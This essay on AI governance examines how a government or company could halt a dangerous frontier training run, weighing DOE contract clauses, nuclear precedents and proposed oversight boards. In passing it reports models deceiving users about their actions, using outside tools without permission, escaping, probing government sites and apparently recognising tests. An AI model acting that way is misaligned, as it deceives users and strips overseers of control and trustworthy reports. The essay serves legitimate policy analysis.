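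The contractor might object that the clause covers only environment, safety and health, and that a limit on hacking ability is none of these. That would be harder to argue if the contractor had accepted the limit in writing. DOE could have set such a limit for Genesis projects in clause H.46, but it didn't.

### Stopping the computers and freezing the weights

The contractor's administrators would have to carry out the halt. They could end the job through the software that manages the cluster. They could also cut the building's power, but that would lose the work since the last save and interrupt everyone else's computing. Either way, the latest saved copy of the model's weights would remain.

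Freezing the weights would take longer, because the administrators would have to find every copy, including backups and any on the testers' machines, and then withdraw people's access. If the contracting officer ordered only a halt to training, the testers could keep running the model. Some testing is probably desirable, because the engineers need to find out why the model lies, so her order should specify who may still run it and on which machines.

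The mechanism for stopping a model can also fail. OpenAI's kill switch didn't work during the September escape, according to TechSpot's headline. In November the company introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI can now stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If OpenAI's monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, they stop the work automatically.

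A full 90 days would stretch the five-month run to about eight months, and the government would pay for most of the delay.

The existing rules are weakest on restarting training. Once the order expired, the contractor would have to resume training, even if nobody had fixed the model. DOE's readiness reviews are for nuclear facilities, so no federal team would have to check the model first. The contracting officer could ask for new tests before lifting the order, but a model that lies may behave well because it recognizes a test. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation.

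### The same run on leased land

Now suppose a company is training the model for itself, in a private data center on land it leases from DOE, and the testers get the same results.

The safety clause probably doesn't apply. DEAR requires it in contracts for work at a "government-owned or leased facility" where DOE has chosen to enforce its own safety standards. "Leased" most naturally means a building that the government rents from someone else. Here the government owns only the ground, and the company isn't working for DOE. The general stop-work clause wouldn't normally be in the lease either, because a lease isn't a contract for work.

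The Occupational Safety and Health Administration could seek a court order, but only if workers were in danger. The federal government might try to use emergency powers or ask a judge for an injunction, but it would need a legal basis, and the company could fight it in court.

DOE would be in a better position if it had bought the training as a service. It could then suspend its own order and stop paying. The company might still finish the model at its own expense and sell it to someone else.

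| | Laboratory contractor, government chips | Company, private data center on DOE land |
|---|---|---|
| Who may halt the run | The contracting officer or the laboratory director | The company |
| Legal ground | General stop-work order; the safety clause only for danger to health or the environment, or an uncorrected breach | The company's own policy; DOE needs a term in the lease |
| Who can stop the computers | The contractor's administrators | The company's administrators; the site operator can cut the power |
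| Who pays | Mostly the government | The company |
| Who restarts | The contracting officer, or the contractor once the order expires | The company |

DOE could write a right to suspend dangerous computing into its leases. Developers would probably resist, because banks may charge more to finance a data center that the landlord can switch off. DOE has the most bargaining power before it signs, and it was still negotiating the Savannah River lease in 2026.

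### OpenAI's own halts

The hypothetical company might well stop without an order. OpenAI halted work on its models twice in the summer of 2026 and then canceled a release.

The first halt followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It later set up a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume. Managers at Los Alamos also approved activities one at a time during the 2004 restart, but OpenAI had no federal official to satisfy. The company reported significant costs and delays. Fortune (2026) reported that the new safeguards would increase the computing needed for parts of training by 20 percent on average. If that increase applied to an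 entire five-month run, the run would take a month longer on the same chips.

OpenAI paused training again in late September after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI would also decide whether it had met that condition. Its rival Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

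Then, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

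OpenAI explained that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). That test is much easier to fail than "imminent danger." A contracting officer relying on the safety clause could hardly have stopped the model for dishonesty, but OpenAI could set whatever standard it liked.

It could also lower the standard later. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company got to make it. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and he expects companies that are behind to be tempted to ignore safety concerns and release their own models. He also doubts that OpenAI deserves so much trust. When its agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks.

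The shelving also did not end the research behind the canceled product. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while it worked on the faults.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

DOE's system for stopping work depends on people agreeing about what is dangerous. At Jefferson Lab, a DOE physics laboratory in Virginia, staff give each task a risk code, and a code still above 3 after precautions is grounds for a stop-work order. The criticality limits for plutonium at Los Alamos also set an agreed threshold for danger.

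AI has no agreed limits of this kind. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that the companies' safety policies were often vague. Anthropic hadn't yet defined the abilities that would put a model in its next risk category, and xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. OpenAI has since applied its "Critical" label to a real model, so a company can apply such a limit in practice. But OpenAI both wrote the limit and judged its own model against it. In the hypothetical case, DOE and the contractor could argue for weeks about whether the test results were bad enough to stop the run.

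Shutting down a training run also doesn't delete copies of the model. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the laboratory might halt its run without knowing that someone else could continue it.

The danger also grows gradually. A pile of plutonium becomes deadly above a certain mass, but a model may get slightly better at hacking every week, with no single day on which it becomes dangerous. The operators of the P reactor in 1988 had a number that was obviously wrong. An AI contractor may have no such number, and can always say that one more week won't make much difference.

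Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes the comparison for a different reason. A nuclear weapon does its damage when someone launches it, but an AI model may do most of its damage later, when people misuse a version the developer has released. If she is right, the decision to release a model may matter more than the decision to train it. The laboratory rules are weakest on release because they cover hazards at a site and the contractor's work, and someone misusing a released model would be elsewhere.

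Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. A government project would take that decision away from the company but might give it to the president.

Frontier AI, like nuclear technology, depends on specialized physical equipment, which helps with a halt. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training frontier models takes enormous, visible data centers and chips that very few companies can make. Each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A government might therefore find a training run more easily than a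 secret enrichment plant. This advantage lasts only while the best models need so much computing, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would make less sense if better algorithms reduced that need. It also doesn't help with a stolen copy of a model, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

### A board that could refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse has published the most detailed plan for halting a government project. She takes no position on whether the government should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but proposes seven features to make such a project safer:

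- rules for reporting dangerous abilities quickly to the project's leaders
- rules for pausing and restarting work
- a board whose decisions bind the project
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk
- a division that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises
- research into ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on the use of AI to speed up AI research

She drew on semi-structured interviews (prepared questions with room for follow-up) with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many people she interviewed or who supported which feature, so the list is better evidence of what one informed researcher recommends than of what experts agree on.

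Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by telling just one person, a designated contact who would carry out the instruction. The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, whoever called the halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would be told within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same contact, because the data center would have no outside connection.

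Hastings-Woodhouse admits that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, so she would require senior staff to approve any pause longer than an hour. The project could instead let staff only request a pause, but that might be too slow if a model could escape within minutes.

Restarting would be much harder than stopping. The technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing was acceptably safe, and the board would probably need a supermajority to approve it. On a five-member board that required four votes, two doubtful members could keep the run stopped. The project would also need the board's approval before starting training, moving on to later training stages, using the model internally or giving it access to more systems.

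In the hypothetical case, the engineer could stop the run on the day of the test results. No order would expire after 90 days, and the contractor would have to show that the model was safe. At Thiokol in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

An act of Congress would give the board its authority, and its members would be civilians with technical expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse models appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board but wants a board that can refuse permission. When the president leaves seats empty on the safety board, DOE can carry on without its advice, but a project that needed four votes from the new board would have to stop if only one member were left. The president would then have a strong reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with people who would always vote yes.

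Even a president with good intentions would find it hard to choose the members. Hastings-Woodhouse wants people who understand catastrophic risks from AI, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas in the study of those risks. Critics could reply that requiring this knowledge would fill the board with people who already expected a disaster.

Her plan also depends on staff being able to speak up. She recommends a formal process for resolving technical disagreements and gives DOE's process as one example, but Fermilab's contract no longer includes it.

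The plan does less about the concentration of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse leaves outside its scope. The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, so it would have no clear authority to object if the president wanted to use a reliable model to spy on political opponents. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) suggests partially remedying this problem in military AI by requiring more than one party to approve the use of force, or by letting people further down refuse illegal orders. He adds that leaders often resist such checks because they usually have to agree to limits on themselves.

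### Other designs

Belfield proposes that countries share control. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at secure sites. They would begin with a pilot project, which would later absorb the remaining projects. He thinks this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one government or by large technology companies. Countries would join partly for access to advanced chips. He also wants governments to assess frontier training runs before they start, and perhaps eventually to approve them in advance.

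Allied governments could object to a dangerous run in a way that a DOE contractor can't. But if every partner could halt the work, a trade dispute might stop it as easily as a safety problem would. If only Washington could halt it, the allies would add little protection. Absorbing the remaining projects would also remove competitors that might expose a bad decision. OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that competition helps prevent concentration of power. As one of the competitors, OpenAI has an interest in this argument, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

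Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, treated a national project mainly as a security problem in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). It warned that American data centers were exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage, and that some might be impossible to protect properly once built. Better security would make a halt more effective because there would be fewer stolen copies. But it would also mean more secrecy, and fewer outsiders who could tell that the project needed halting.

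FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes something more modest, a contractor-run research center under the Department of Commerce that would test models, develop standards and investigate security risks. Its staff could earn more than federal employees, which matters because new PhDs at AI companies often make twice the pay limit for most government workers. FAS compares the full version of the center to an existing one with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

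Such a laboratory could give a contracting officer test results that didn't come from the contractor whose run she was considering stopping. But FAS proposes it as a source of expertise, not as a regulator with the power to halt work. It would also help Commerce promote exports of American AI, so its managers might be pressured to play down a fault in a model the department wanted to sell abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and licensed nuclear power.

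### Who could block a model under the federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in DOE and bar developers of the most powerful models from releasing them without taking part. A company that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill would not bar a company from releasing a model simply because the model did badly in testing.

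The bill would do little in the hypothetical case. Its ban covers only releasing a model outside the developer's control, so the contractor could keep training. DOE would also be testing a model it had ordered itself. The department's computers, cleared staff and experience with dangerous technology are good reasons to put the program there, but weaker reasons to let it examine its own work.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would protect companies from officials who wanted to punish them, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after its dispute with the Department of Defense. But the government would have difficulty proving that the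 danger was imminent, as a contracting officer would under the safety clause. If a model's abilities grew a little each week, the government might not be able to prove its case until the model was already dangerous.

### Delay and rivals

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that any design able to stop a training run can also let someone else get ahead. She doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

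Companies already face this problem because they are racing one another. In August 2026, as OpenAI was tightening its safety practices, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A single government project would remove that race within the United States but not the race with China, which President Trump gave as his reason for not "putting on brakes" that September.

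The objection is serious if China is close behind and would use a dangerous model before the United States had a safe one. It is much weaker if the model is too unreliable for anyone to control, because the first country to finish would then be the first to have an accident. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the people who track China's progress separate from the people building the model, so that the builders couldn't exaggerate the threat to avoid a pause. She also recommends telling China about a long pause and using the pause to open negotiations. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but an American official who halted a run would still have to decide how much to tell Beijing about the model.
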